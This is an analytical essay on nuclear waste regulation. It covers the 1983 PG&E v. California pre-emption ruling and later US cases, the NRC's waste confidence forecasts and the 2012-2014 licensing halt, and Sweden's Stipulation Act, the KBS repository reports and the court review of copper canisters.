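California argued that the dispute was not ripe, meaning it was too early for a court to decide. The justices rejected that argument for the waste condition because pre-emption was mostly a question of law and waiting would have been expensive for the utilities, which needed 12 to 14 years to plan and build a nuclear plant. Pacific Gas & Electric had spent at least $10 million on one project before filing its first notice with the state. But the justices declined to rule on the separate requirement for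 interim storage of spent fuel, because the Energy Commission would apply it plant by plant and might never find a plant's storage inadequate.

Justice White, writing for seven members of the U.S. Supreme Court, then rejected the broadest argument for the state, that California could forbid construction until the federal government had satisfied the state's safety concerns. In his view, the federal government had occupied the entire field of nuclear safety, except for a few powers that Congress had expressly given to the states. A moratorium "grounded in safety concerns" would fall inside that field and contradict the NRC's judgment that construction could safely continue while the waste problem remained unsolved. The California law could therefore survive only if it had a purpose other than safety.

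White found an economic rationale for the moratorium in a report by the Assembly committee that had proposed the legislation. The committee called the waste problem "largely economic or the result of poor planning, not safety related". Without a permanent disposal method, spent fuel would fill the storage ponds, and utilities might face unpredictable costs or have to shut reactors down. At the time, American plants had accumulated about 8,000 metric tons of spent fuel, and a congressional research office warned that some reactors might run out of space by the mid-1990s.

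The utilities also argued that the moratorium conflicted with federal decisions about waste. White replied that the NRC had allowed companies to build reactors but had not ordered them to, so a company could comply with both governments by not building. The NRC had also considered only whether new plants would be safe, not whether they would be good investments.

In December 1982, while the case was pending, Congress passed a federal waste law. Senator McClure had persuaded the Senate to add a clause declaring that the new law satisfied any legal requirement for an approved disposal technology and facilities. If enacted, the clause might have ended California's moratorium without any change in the technology. The House left it out, and the bill's manager there explained that this was "to insure that there be no preemption". Justice White declined to read the clause into the law after Congress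 had considered and dropped it.

The last argument was that California was obstructing Congress's aim of promoting nuclear power. White agreed that promotion remained a primary purpose of the Atomic Energy Act, but said Congress did not intend it "at all costs". He wrote that Congress had left the states enough authority for nuclear development to be "slowed or even stopped for economic reasons", and that Congress could change this division of authority if it disliked the result.

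The Court limited its review to ripeness and pre-emption, and held only that federal law did not pre-empt the waste condition, which it accepted as an economic measure. It did not consider whether the Energy Commission was right in 1978 to find that no federally approved disposal technology existed, or whether anyone was likely to develop one. It also did not say what would count as a "demonstrated" technology. Justice White wrote that California's own interpretation of the phrase would have been useful, but he did not need it to decide the case.

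### Was the economic purpose a pretext?

The utilities doubted that the law was really about economics. They pointed out that it set no limit on what a disposal method could cost, so the state would have to lift the moratorium even if the method was very expensive. White answered that nobody could estimate the cost until the federal government had chosen a method. The utilities also noted that the state's Public Utilities Commission could already reject uneconomic plants one at a time. White thought legislators could make the same judgment for all plants at once, since uncertainty about waste disposal affected every plant.

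The law's origins were harder to explain away. Proposition 15 openly referred to harm to California's land and people, and one of the law's companion sections ordered a study of whether underground reactors would improve public safety. White said only that these measures were not before the Court and did not "taint" the waste condition.

White then gave two reasons for not looking further into the state's motives. Legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons, so a court cannot easily identify a single motive. The motive also would have made little practical difference in this case, because a state that wanted no reactors could refuse each one on economic grounds. He thought that if California had misused its authority, Congress should deal with it.

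Enright had anticipated the danger in this approach, citing *Perez v. Campbell*, a 1971 case in which the Supreme Court warned that states could nullify unwanted federal laws simply by publishing a committee report that gave some other purpose. California's main evidence of its economic purpose was a committee report. White distinguished *Perez* because the state law in that case had actually conflicted with a federal one. The distinction is fair, but it does not make the committee's report better evidence of what legislators wanted.

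Tarlock approved of the result but called the line between safety and economics a "transparent and uncertain fiction". He thought White had given other states a guide to drafting their laws, and he warned that later courts might not take a stated purpose at face value. His criticism is persuasive on the waste condition. Spent fuel is expensive to store and hard to get rid of because it is dangerous, so a legislator who worried about the cost was worrying about a consequence of the danger. But the economic argument still had some substance, because the law left the judgment about a method's safety to the federal government, and running out of storage space was a financial risk for utilities even if no radiation ever escaped.

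Dry storage has since reduced that risk, which leaves the unknown cost of disposal as the better economic reason for the moratorium.

### Justice Blackmun's alternative

Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Stevens, agreed that California should win but thought its motive should not matter. In his view, Congress had reserved to the federal government only decisions about how to build and run a nuclear plant safely. A state could still refuse to have one "for any reason", including fear of a meltdown.

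He argued that under White's rule, nobody in government would weigh the dangers of a proposed reactor against the costs and risks of other ways to generate electricity. The NRC examined the dangers but did not make this comparison. If states had to ignore the dangers when comparing the options, only the utility that wanted to build the plant would be free to consider all of these factors.

Blackmun also saw a weakness in White's concern for federal policy. A ban on new reactors holds back nuclear power, and so obstructs Congress's aims, just as much whether legislators fear accidents or high bills. White answered that Congress itself had divided authority by subject, giving safety to the federal government and economics to the states. On that view, a court could uphold one state's moratorium and strike down another state's identical one if their legislatures had different reasons. Blackmun's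 rule would avoid that result, but it would also give states a stronger veto than the majority thought Congress had intended.

### Vermont says too much

Later courts considered effects as well as motives. Under the test summarized in the Congressional Research Service's *State Authority to Regulate Nuclear Power* (2011), federal law pre-empted a state law if it was grounded in concerns about radiological safety, or if it had a "direct and substantial" effect on the safety of building and operating nuclear plants, whatever its purpose.

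Vermont soon had trouble with the purpose part of the test. The federal licence for the state's only nuclear plant, Vermont Yankee, was due to expire in March 2012, and its owner, Entergy, wanted another twenty years. *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee, LLC v. Shumlin*, the appeals court's opinion published on FindLaw, describes how the state gave its legislature control over the plant's future. A 2005 law barred Entergy from storing spent fuel produced after the expiry date without the legislature's approval. A 2006 law required the same approval for the plant to operate at all after that date.

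The stated reasons for both laws resembled California's. The 2006 law required legislators to consider the state's need for power, the economics and environmental effects of storing waste, and the alternatives to nuclear energy. In 2010, soon after Entergy disclosed a leak of radioactive tritium, the state Senate rejected a bill to let the plant keep operating. The NRC renewed the federal licence anyway in 2011, and Entergy sued.

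The Second Circuit ruled for Entergy in 2013. According to Justia's summary, *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee v. Shumlin* (2013), federal law pre-empted both statutes, and the state could not enforce their main provisions. The judges considered the legislative record as well as the stated purposes, and found that lawmakers had repeatedly discussed safety. Some lawmakers knew that the subject was off limits and had looked for other words. Vermont could point to White's reluctance to probe motives, but White had read California's committee report before accepting the economic explanation, and Vermont's record was much less helpful to the state.

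Judge Carney agreed with the result but showed little enthusiasm for the rule. According to The Commons' *Federal appeals court State does not have authority to shut down Vermont*, she wrote that nobody who read the record could fairly deny that safety concerns lay behind the laws. But she blamed the outcome on the Supreme Court's phrase "grounded in safety concerns", rather than on the text of the Atomic Energy Act or the Court's holdings. The phrase came from White's discussion of a hypothetical safety moratorium. Blackmun had called that discussion unnecessary to the decision because the Court had found California's motive was economic.

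Vermont's case was also harder to win than California's because Vermont was trying to close a plant that the NRC had just authorized to keep running, whereas California had barred new reactors and exempted its existing ones. Entergy shut the plant, Vermont Yankee, at the end of 2014 anyway, for financial reasons.

### Virginia Uranium and the limits of motive

The Supreme Court returned to the subject in *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019). Virginia had banned uranium mining. A company that wanted to mine a large deposit there argued that the state was really worried about radiation from the later steps, when a mill extracts uranium from the ore and leaves radioactive residue. The NRC regulates those steps but not conventional mining on private land.

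Virginia won by six votes to three, but the six did not all agree on whether judges should examine a state's motives. Justice Gorsuch, writing for himself and two others, objected to judges searching for hidden purposes behind a law on a subject Congress had left to the states. He accepted that the 1983 decision had involved such an inquiry, but thought it might be appropriate only where a state law came close to the NRC's core powers over building and operating nuclear plants. Justice Ginsburg and two others agreed that Virginia could ban mining but did not join his wider criticism of inquiries into motive. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the three dissenters, argued that a state could not indirectly regulate the radiation hazards of milling and waste storage by banning mining.

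The decision gave states more freedom over activities the NRC does not regulate, but it did not overrule the 1983 case or adopt Blackmun's position. A moratorium on new reactors is much closer to the NRC's core powers than a ban on mining, so a court could still examine why legislators passed a moratorium.

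## Could the federal regulator keep licensing reactors before waste disposal was solved?

The NRC kept licensing reactors in other states while California refused to certify new ones until there was a way to dispose of the waste. It relied on a forecast that disposal would be available when it was needed. Federal courts accepted this approach in principle. But in 2012 one court found the analysis behind the latest forecast inadequate, and the NRC withheld final licences for power reactors for two years.

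### The petition to stop licensing

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, asked the NRC to adopt a national rule close to California's. Under it, the agency would hold formal proceedings on whether high-level waste could be permanently disposed of without undue risk, and would withhold operating licences until it found that this was possible. The Atomic Energy Act forbids the NRC to license a reactor if doing so would be "inimical" to public health and safety. The NRDC argued that a 1,000-megawatt reactor would produce about eight metric tons of plutonium over forty years, so nobody could call it safe without knowing that its waste could be disposed of safely.

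In June 1977, the NRC refused to stop licensing reactors until waste disposal was solved. The Second Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978) quotes its reasons. The agency already checked that each reactor could store its fuel temporarily, and it would examine permanent disposal when somebody applied to open a repository. Until then, it thought it "neither necessary nor reasonable" to demand proof that a disposal method was available. It required only reasonable confidence that the waste could be disposed of safely by the time disposal was likely to become necessary, and said it would stop licensing reactors if it lost that confidence. The NRC therefore agreed with the NRDC that disposal mattered to licensing, but it required less evidence that disposal would be possible.

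The NRC's confidence depended partly on the plans of another agency, the Energy Research and Development Administration. In October 1976 President Ford had called for the government to develop and demonstrate a repository by 1985, and the agency had expanded its search for sites. An NRC official told a Senate committee in 1977 that the NRC's position rested partly on the "momentum and priorities" of that programme, and that a change in either could affect the position.

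The Second Circuit ruled for the NRC, mainly because Congress had known that waste disposal was unsolved. In 1959, before the first commercial plants had operating licences, a congressional committee held long hearings on waste and heard that nobody had a permanent solution. Congress let licensing go ahead. In 1973 and 1974, the Union of Concerned Scientists, Friends of the Earth and other groups asked Congress for a halt, but Congress instead told the regulator to give waste a higher priority. The judges concluded that Congress had never meant to require a finding on disposal before a reactor could run. They were interpreting the statute and gave the forecast little scrutiny.

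The NRDC had also argued that the government would lack the "full incentive" to build a repository on time unless reactor licences depended on it. The judges replied that this was an argument for Congress and did not consider whether it was right.

### From confidence to a date

The next challenge arose because plants were running out of room for spent fuel. Vermont Yankee and Prairie Island, a plant in Minnesota, had small cooling pools because their owners had expected to send the fuel away. Without more space, Vermont Yankee would have had to close in August 1978, and Prairie Island's two reactors by the spring of 1979. The owners asked the NRC to let them pack the fuel more tightly, raising the limit from 600 fuel assemblies to 2,000 at Vermont Yankee and from 198 to 687 at Prairie Island. Minnesota's pollution agency and an anti-nuclear coalition in New England objected that the plants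 might become permanent waste sites after their licences ran out. The parties then expected the licences to run out in 2007–09.

An NRC appeal board agreed that the likelihood of a repository by then was relevant. It admitted it was unsure what it would have concluded on its own, but it treated the 1977 refusal as settling the question. NRC Commissioner Bradford objected that no evidentiary hearing had ever tested the 1977 statement. The NRC had given its confidence as a reason not to hold an inquiry, and the board was now relying on that statement in place of an inquiry.

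In *State of Minnesota v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1979), the federal appeals court in Washington sent the cases back to the NRC. It told the agency to consider whether there was "reasonable assurance" of an off-site solution by 2007–09 and, if not, whether the spent fuel could safely stay at the plants after that. The judges left the permissions for denser storage in force, since cancelling them would have shut the plants. They also let the NRC settle the question for all plants through a general rule, partly because the answer "can never rise above a prediction".

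Judge Tamm agreed with the result but thought the court should have said plainly that federal law required these findings. In an earlier case he had written that environmental law forbids officials from "glibly assuring critics" that technological progress will save everyone from the consequences of today's decisions. A correspondent later argued that the 1979 ruling, read with Tamm's opinion, called for a halt to licensing. The NRC answered that the court had not intended one.

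The NRC began its inquiry that October and widened it to ask whether safe disposal was possible at all. The NRC's *Waste Confidence Decision* (1984) found reasonable assurance on five points:

- safe disposal in a mined geological repository is technically feasible;
- at least one repository would be available by 2007–09, with enough room for each reactor's waste within 30 years of the end of its licence;
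- the waste would be in safe hands until then;
- spent fuel could stay safely in storage for at least 30 years after a reactor's licence expired;
- extra storage would be available if anyone needed it.

The predicted date fell in exactly the years the court had asked about. The NRC gave considerable weight to the federal waste law of 1982, which had set a schedule and provided funding for the repository programme. Public interest groups replied that the law was too ambiguous to support a date. For example, the Energy Department and the NRC's staff disagreed about whether the NRC had to give its preliminary views on a site before or after detailed investigation of the rock. The NRC acknowledged that people might interpret the law differently, but saw it as evidence of a strong national commitment. It also described its decision as unavoidably a prediction, and promised to review it at least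 every five years until a repository opened.

### How the forecast slipped

The D.C. Circuit's *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012) recounts how the prediction changed. The table also includes the federal goal the NRC relied on in 1977.

| Date of statement | Repository expected | Time left to wait | Safe storage after a reactor's licence ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 (presidential goal) | 1985 | 9 years | No figure |
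| 1984 | 2007–09 | 23–25 years | At least 30 years |
| 1990 | By 2025 | Up to 35 years | At least 30 years |
| 1999 (no change) | By 2025 | Up to 26 years | At least 30 years |
| 2010 | "When necessary" | No date | At least 60 years |

Between 1976 and 1990, the expected date for a repository moved back by forty years. If a date keeps moving back by more than a year every year, it never arrives. Three dates are not much of a trend, and the first was a politician's goal that may have been deliberately ambitious, but by 1990 the record gave good reason to doubt any new date. The 1990 forecast failed too, since the country still had no repository at the end of 2025.

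In 2010 the Energy Department withdrew its application for Yucca Mountain, which left no candidate site. The NRC treated this history of failure mainly as experience that would help the next attempt. It expected open decision-making to produce a consensus on a site, and noted that federal law still required a repository programme. But the NRC no longer gave a date for a repository. In their brief in *State of New York v. NRC*, the states complained that the agency had abandoned any effort to set a target date, and the NRC answered that no law required one.

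The new wording also made the forecast very hard to prove wrong. A repository becomes necessary when storage stops being safe. If a reactor's licence expires in year *E* and its fuel can stay safely in storage for *S* years after that, the deadline is

*E* + *S*.

For a licence that expired in 2009, the 1984 finding gave a deadline of 2039 and the 2010 finding gave 2069. A twenty-year licence renewal would have moved the 2069 deadline to 2089. Each increase in the estimate of safe storage time postponed the deadline, even without progress on disposal. This is reasonable as engineering, since better storage makes a repository less urgent, but it meant decades could pass before anyone could say the NRC had been mistaken.

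### What the court found missing in 2012

Four states, several environmental groups and the Prairie Island Indian Community, whose land is near the Minnesota plant, challenged the 2010 findings. They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions but does not require them to choose the least harmful option. An agency must write a full environmental impact statement unless a shorter assessment shows no significant effect.

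The NRC argued that its findings were not a major decision because they did not license anything. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, reasoning that nobody could contest the findings when a particular plant applied for a licence, so they were in effect a stage of every licensing decision. The judges then identified three gaps in the NRC's analysis.

The NRC had not studied what would happen if the country never built a repository. Its "reasonable assurance" of success still left failure likely enough that the agency had to consider the consequences. Chief Judge Sentelle wrote that the agency "apparently has no long-term plan other than hoping for a geologic repository".

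The NRC based its assessment of leaks from cooling pools on past leaks. Some had contaminated groundwater, but the NRC had reasoned that they did negligible harm to health in the near term. The judges said that the harm might have been limited by local conditions or "sheer luck". Because the NRC was adding thirty years to the period it considered safe, it needed to study the risk of leaks during those extra years.

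The NRC had also studied how likely a fire was if fuel in a pool became exposed to air, but not how much damage the fire would do. The expected harm from an accident is its probability multiplied by the damage it would cause, so calculating it requires estimates of both. Even an unlikely accident can have a large expected harm if the damage would be enormous. According to the court, an agency may leave out the damage estimate only when the probability is effectively zero.

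The judges vacated, or cancelled, the findings and the accompanying storage rule because the analysis could not support them. They did not find that storage was unsafe or that a repository was impossible. They shared the challengers' "considerable skepticism" about whether anyone could overcome the political obstacles to a site, but they did not need to decide that point.

### The halt of 2012–2014

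The cancelled rule had let the NRC issue and renew licences without studying long-term storage at each site. Ten days after the ruling, 24 groups asked the agency to suspend final licensing decisions, according to the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy's *NRC Halts Nuclear Reactor Licensing Decisions* (2012). On 7 August the NRC agreed not to issue any licence that depended on the rule until it had dealt with the court's objections. Its staff kept reviewing applications, and the order did not require any operating plant to close.

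This was a narrow federal conditional moratorium. It would end once there was an adequate environmental analysis, and the NRC could both do that analysis and declare it finished. The NRC gave its staff until 5 September 2014. They published a draft in September 2013, the commissioners approved the final rule on 26 August 2014, and the halt ended when the rule took effect that October. California's Energy Commission, by contrast, has been waiting since 1978 for a federal approval that the commission has no power to give.

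According to World Nuclear News' *NRC approves final rule on used fuel storage*, the halt affected 24 licensing actions, including 12 combined licences to build and run new reactors and eight renewals for existing reactors. But when the NRC lifted the halt, only the licence renewals for the two Limerick reactors in Pennsylvania and a fuel store at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland were waiting for a final decision. Most applicants probably lost little time, because the NRC had continued its reviews during the halt. The count doesn't include companies that the uncertainty may have discouraged from applying.

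### Storage without a repository

The NRC based the new rule on further analysis, not on any progress towards disposal. In 2016 the court repeated its earlier observation that the country did not have even a prospective site. The NRC had, however, written a full impact statement on storage after reactors close, which covered leaks, fires and indefinite storage if no repository ever opens. It also dropped the name "waste confidence" and called the new regulation the Continued Storage rule.

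The D.C. Circuit's *State of New York v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2016) describes the assumptions behind the analysis: that operators will move all the fuel out of a reactor's pool within sixty years after the reactor closes, that someone will then replace the dry storage containers every hundred years, and that institutions capable of looking after the fuel will exist for as long as it needs care.

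The last assumption, that institutional control will continue, matters most. The NRC conceded that a failure of control would be "catastrophic", but considered the risk remote, partly because the sites are highly visible and a government would be unlikely to abandon them. That is plausible for the next few decades, but nobody has relevant experience over thousands of years. Even the regulator's own plans can change quickly. In February 2026 the NRC dropped three proposed rules on securing a repository and protecting spent fuel, partly because a presidential order had changed its priorities, according to Nuclear News' *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026). Existing protections remained, but the episode suggests how much can change in the hundred years between container replacements.

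States, environmental groups and a Native American community challenged the new rule and lost. Judge Sentelle wrote the opinion, as he had in 2012. The NRDC wanted the NRC to calculate the probability that the country would fail to find a site. The court accepted a discussion without a number, noting that the NRDC had not suggested a way to calculate one. The states objected that the fire analysis used population figures from only two places. The NRC admitted that an accident could be worse at sites in more densely populated areas, and its earthquake data covered only about 70 per cent of reactor sites. The judges replied that the law required the analysis to be thorough but did not require it to be perfect.

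The challengers also argued that the NRC should have considered ending reactor licensing as an alternative. The court answered that this question belonged in the review of each plant. Opponents of a plant can ask the NRC to refuse a licence, but under the new rule they generally cannot reopen its national findings on the effects of storing waste unless they obtain a waiver by showing special circumstances.

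The commissioners approved the rule by four votes to none, though their chairman, Allison Macfarlane, dissented from part of it. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, complained that the NRC had given up on confidence in a repository and now accepted storage even for millennia. That description is one-sided, but the NRC's position had changed. In 1977 it said it would not license reactors without confidence that the waste would be disposed of. By 2014 it had an analysis that let licensing continue even if disposal never happened.

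### Prediction against demonstration

The strongest reason for relying on a prediction is that a new reactor does not need a repository when it starts running. Its fuel spends years inside the reactor and at least five more cooling in a pool. If storage is safe until then, a country that waits for disposal gives up electricity now to avoid a problem that would arise much later. The NRC's forecasts about storage have also been far more accurate than those about repositories. Pools and containers have held spent fuel for decades longer than their designers planned, and the NRC found little harm to health from the leaks that did occur.

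A demonstration test would have badly hurt the industry. The Second Circuit noted in 1978 that no commercial reactor would have been running if the regulator had insisted on a finding about permanent disposal from the start. Congress plainly did not want that result, though some of the NRC's critics might have welcomed it.

The main weakness of the prediction was that nobody was penalized if it proved wrong. Reactors that operated on the basis of the 1984 forecast kept their licences when 2009 passed without a repository, and the spent fuel they had produced remained. The D.C. Circuit cited an estimate that the country's spent fuel might reach 150,000 metric tons by 2050. The NRC's approach shifted much of the burden of delay from the industry to whoever has to look after the fuel later.

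The NRC was also poorly placed to make the forecast. It could judge rock and containers, but the date depended on Congress, the Energy Department and communities that did not want the waste. A federal review warned the president in March 1979 that these institutional problems might well be harder than the technical ones. In 2012 the NRC told the court that overcoming political obstacles was not its responsibility. The NRC would also have had to stop much of its own work if it had announced that it had lost confidence.

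Courts could correct only some of this. Under NEPA, they could make the NRC study the possibility of failure, but they could not make it stop licensing reactors because failure had become likely. Even this limited check may change, because the NRC proposed new rules for its environmental reviews in July 2026. The attorneys general of fourteen states filed comments on the proposal (Attorneys General 2026). Power Magazine reports that it would not eliminate the reviews.

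The NRC's prediction could have had more force if missing the date had carried a consequence. In 1984, the NRC might have said that it would issue no new licences after 2009 unless a repository was open. It could have kept licensing reactors until then, and the industry and the government would have had twenty-five years' notice. The NRC did promise regular reviews, but when a date began to look unrealistic, it was free to choose a later one.

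## How did Sweden decide that its condition had been met?

In June 1979 the Swedish government ruled that the nuclear industry had met a legal requirement to show how and where high-level waste could be stored with absolute safety. The ruling allowed new reactors to load fuel. California's Energy Commission had reviewed its own waste condition the year before and left the state's ban in place. Sweden has worked on a repository ever since, and in mid-2026 the company building it still lacked permission to start tunnelling.

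### The coalition bargain

The 1976 election ended more than forty years of Social Democratic government and made Thorbjörn Fälldin, leader of the anti-nuclear Centre Party, prime minister. His coalition partners, the Liberals and the Conservatives, supported nuclear power. *"Solving" The High-level Waste Problem*, a history by the anti-nuclear campaign Folkkampanjen, says they refused to govern with him unless he let a finished reactor, Barsebäck 2, start up. Fälldin agreed, and his party got to choose the energy minister.

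The Centre Party then wrote the Stipulation Act, which Parliament passed in April 1977, when six reactors were running and two more were nearly finished. The Act required special government permission to load fuel into any reactor whose owner had not applied for final approval by October 1976. KBS's *Safe Handling and Storage of High Level Radioactive Waste* (1979), an industry summary, translates the Act's two options for getting permission. The owner could produce a reprocessing contract and demonstrate "how and where an absolutely safe final storage" of the leftover waste was possible, or skip reprocessing and demonstrate the same for the spent fuel itself.

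The government therefore decided whether the condition had been met. Unlike California's commission, it could grant permission without waiting for any other body. It was also a coalition whose members disagreed about whether the reactors should run at all.

The Swedish phrase *helt säker* can mean "completely safe" as well as "absolutely safe". The Act set no risk limit and did not say how long the storage had to be safe. Notes accompanying the bill called for detailed information on the form of the waste, the design of the store and the transport, so that the safety could be evaluated, but they did not specify what level of safety was enough. Folkkampanjen argues that completely safe storage is technically impossible and that the Act should have stopped any more reactors from starting. On that reading the Act was a permanent ban, and it is hard to see why it described two routes to a permit.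 A looser reading makes the routes usable but leaves "absolutely" with very little meaning. The wording suited a coalition whose members wanted opposite results, because it postponed their argument until an owner applied for a permit.

### The industry's answer

In December 1976, before the Act passed, the four nuclear utilities set up a joint project called KBS, short for the Swedish for "nuclear fuel safety". The project published its first report, KBS-1, a year later. It could build on an earlier recommendation by a government commission to reprocess the fuel and bury the residue in rock.

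KBS-1 described the reprocessing option. A French company would reprocess the fuel, melt the remaining waste into glass and return it to Sweden in steel cylinders no earlier than 1990. The cylinders would cool for about 30 years in an underground store. Workers would then seal each one in lead and titanium, lower it into a hole about 500 metres down and pack sand and clay around it.

The safety argument relied on several barriers. KBS expected the titanium to last at least 1,000 years and the lead at least 500, but assumed that together they would last only 1,000. By then the waste would be much less toxic. Groundwater would then reach the glass, but tests indicated that flowing water needed 3,000 years to dissolve one millimetre of it. The sand and clay would slow whatever escaped.

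The plan did not explain what would happen to the plutonium removed during reprocessing. Folkkampanjen calls this a serious omission, and it was one if the plan is judged as a plan for all of Sweden's waste. But the Act's first route required only a contract and a safe place for the residue, so Parliament was partly responsible for the gap.

To show where the waste could go, geologists investigated five places and chose three for further study, drilling to about 500 metres at each. One was Sternö, near Karlshamn on the south coast. KBS stressed that it was not proposing a site for a real repository, but trying to establish that Swedish bedrock was suitable for one. This was a reasonable first step, but it interpreted "where" loosely.

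### The refusal of 1978

Ringhals 3, which belonged to the State Power Board, was the first reactor to need a decision. Johansson (1978), in *Radioactive Waste From Nuclear Power Plants*, reviewed the application in September 1978 and noted that the reactor had already been approved under the atomic energy and radiation protection laws, which left only the waste condition to be met.

The government sent KBS-1 to reviewers in Sweden and abroad, including 23 foreign authorities. According to Folkkampanjen, they criticised almost every detail, and most severely the lack of any bedrock that met the report's own requirements. The campaign is not a neutral source, but ministers also doubted the bedrock and refused permission because nobody had shown that a suitable formation large enough for the waste existed. KBS dates the decision to 5 October 1978 and Folkkampanjen to 29 September, possibly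 the day ministers announced it.

In other respects the government accepted KBS's methods and conclusions. The Conservative leader, Gösta Bohman, told reporters that the reactors were now 99 per cent ready to start. Folkkampanjen says that a Conservative and a Liberal politician had secretly worked out the terms with a member of the KBS project. That evening, Centre Party members from around the country protested that their leaders had been tricked. The coalition broke up, and the Liberals formed a minority government.

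Fälldin's party had secured a refusal but lost most of the argument, because the cabinet had accepted the glass, the canister and the clay. The industry now needed only to find enough good rock, and the party had agreed to let the Nuclear Power Inspectorate judge the evidence that it had done so.

### The vote on Sternö

More drilling followed at Sternö. The inspectorate said it lacked geological expertise, and a special group of eight geologists supervised the work. Seven of them concluded that the boreholes showed the rock was unsuitable.

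The inspectorate's board, made up mostly of politicians, ruled by a majority that the application met the Act anyway. According to Folkkampanjen, the board included one Centre Party member and five from parties that supported nuclear power. The board wrote that "the importance of the rock barrier must not be exaggerated" as long as the other barriers worked. It approved a part of the Sternö rock where nobody had drilled.

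The board's argument about barriers had merit, because a repository with a very good canister can tolerate poorer rock, and a regulator should judge the whole system. But ministers had already accepted the canister in 1978, and had refused permission because they wanted evidence about the rock. The new boreholes, which people came to call "political boreholes", supplied that evidence, and nearly all the geologists thought it was unfavourable. *Model or Muddle?*, a critical history of Swedish waste policy, says that the proof of safety depended on crack-free rock, and that the board could find such rock only where nobody had drilled holes that could reveal cracks.

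The Liberal government approved KBS-1 in June 1979. The reactors Ringhals 3 and Forsmark 1 received fuelling permits that year, and two more reactors later received theirs based on the same report. Folkkampanjen, which calls the affair a scandal, concedes that the decision did not break the Act "in a strictly legal sense", because the government had the right to decide what was safe.

The argument over nuclear power still continued, and after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the Social Democrats agreed to a referendum, which Sweden held in 1980. Parliament then allowed twelve reactors in all and planned to phase them out by about 2010, but later politicians abandoned that deadline. The limit on the number of reactors therefore resulted from the referendum rather than from a finding about waste.

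### A new method and a weaker law

The industry soon dropped much of what the government had approved. Reprocessing was expensive, and the United States was pressing other countries to give it up because of the risk of nuclear weapons. By 1980 Swedish policy was to bury spent fuel whole. In June 1978 a second report, KBS-2, had described how to do this, using copper canisters instead of titanium ones. Only six of the 23 foreign authorities that had reviewed KBS-1 also reviewed KBS-2, and Folkkampanjen says that those that did not included many of the strongest critics. No reactor received its permit on the basis of KBS-2.

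In 1983 the industry published KBS-3, a fuller version of the copper design, which is still the Swedish method.

| | KBS-1, approved 1979 | KBS-3, as proposed for Forsmark |
|---|---|---|
| Waste | Glass containing reprocessing residue | Whole spent fuel |
| Canister | Steel inside lead and titanium | Cast iron inside 50 mm of copper |
| Packing around it | Mostly sand, with some bentonite clay | Bentonite clay |
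| Rock | Sternö, in the south | Forsmark, on the Baltic coast |
| Depth | About 500 m | About 470 m |
| Reactors it helped to license | Ringhals 3 and 4, Forsmark 1 and 2 | Forsmark 3, Oskarshamn 3 |

The last two reactors received permission to load fuel in June 1984, under a new Act on Nuclear Activities that had replaced the Stipulation Act. A reactor owner no longer had to demonstrate absolutely safe storage before starting up. Instead, according to *The Division of Responsibilities between the State and Power Companies* (Persson 2014), the owner must dispose of its waste safely and, together with the other owners, submit a research programme to the government every three years, with specific plans for at least the next six years. The government can attach conditions to further research. Owners also pay a fee, based on the electricity they produce, into a state fund for disposal and for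 dismantling the reactors.

Folkkampanjen calls the 1984 Act a meek law and expected the reviews to become a formality. The Act did make it easier to keep a reactor running while disposal remained unsolved. But it also required owners to keep doing research and providing money for as long as the waste needed a repository, whereas the Stipulation Act required nothing more of an owner once its reactor had a permit.

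### How KBS-3 is meant to work

Like Finland's repository at Onkalo, KBS-3 relies on copper canisters, bentonite clay and deep rock as barriers. The canister is the main barrier, and its iron insert makes it strong enough to withstand pressure and movement in the rock. If a canister fails, the clay and rock delay whatever leaks out. The Forsmark repository would hold about 6,000 canisters, each containing roughly two tonnes of waste.

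SKB, the waste company owned by the nuclear operators, submitted a safety analysis covering a million years after closure. Analysts cannot predict exactly what will happen over such a long period, so they consider different ways the barriers might fail. An earthquake might shear a canister, for example, or flowing water might wear away the clay and bring corrosive chemicals to the copper. For each scenario, they estimate how many canisters would fail and when, how much radioactive material would reach the surface, and what dose people living there would receive.

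They then compare the total risk with a limit. Section 5 of the Swedish regulator's rule SSMFS 2008:37 sets it at one in a million per year, for a representative person in the group most at risk. If scenario 1 has probability *p*₁ and would expose that person to an annual risk of harm *h*₁, and so on for the others, the designers must show that

*p*₁*h*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂ + … ≤ 1/1,000,000.

Suppose that a scenario had a 1 in 100 chance of happening and would then give the person a 1 in 100,000 risk each year. It would add one in ten million to the total, a tenth of the limit. If analysts had overlooked a form of corrosion that made the scenario five times as likely, the repository would still pass, but at twenty times as likely it would fail. (These figures are invented, to show the arithmetic.)

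To allow for uncertainty, SKB deliberately overestimated how often earthquakes would occur and assumed that every fracture zone would move again. The Land and Environment Court (2018), which reviewed the project for the government, concluded that these pessimistic assumptions left little uncertainty about earthquakes.

The court also decided how much proof it could reasonably require. It wanted a full demonstration of safety for the first 1,000 years. It did not think anyone could fully investigate leaks 100,000 years or more ahead, and it would accept uncertainties about the distant future if together they were small compared with the risk limit. But it did not count research that SKB planned to do after the government's decision. Nobody had been this clear about the standard of proof in 1979.

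### The dispute over copper

SKB chose Forsmark in 2009 and applied for permission to build there in March 2011. By then, researchers at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm had challenged one of SKB's central assumptions, that copper would corrode very slowly once no oxygen gas remained in the repository. In papers published from 2007 onwards, they reported that water corrodes copper even without oxygen gas.

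After hearings in the autumn of 2017, the court gave its opinion in January 2018. It was unanimous. The judges and technical experts approved the site, and found the uncertainties about the rock and clay acceptable. They were not satisfied about the canister, and listed five problems:

- corrosion in oxygen-free water;
- pits in the copper caused by sulphide, a sulphur compound;
- cracks caused by sulphide in copper under stress;
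- hydrogen making the canister brittle;
- radiation making the pitting, cracking or brittleness worse.

The court could not conclude that the repository would meet the risk limit, though it did not find that the canisters would fail. SKB's calculations left a significant margin below the limit, and the court was prepared to let further uncertainties use up some of it. But it considered these uncertainties too serious, and SKB's analysis of them too incomplete, to rely on that margin. It advised the government to allow the project only if SKB supplied more evidence on the canister, and it wanted a new calculation of the overall risk.

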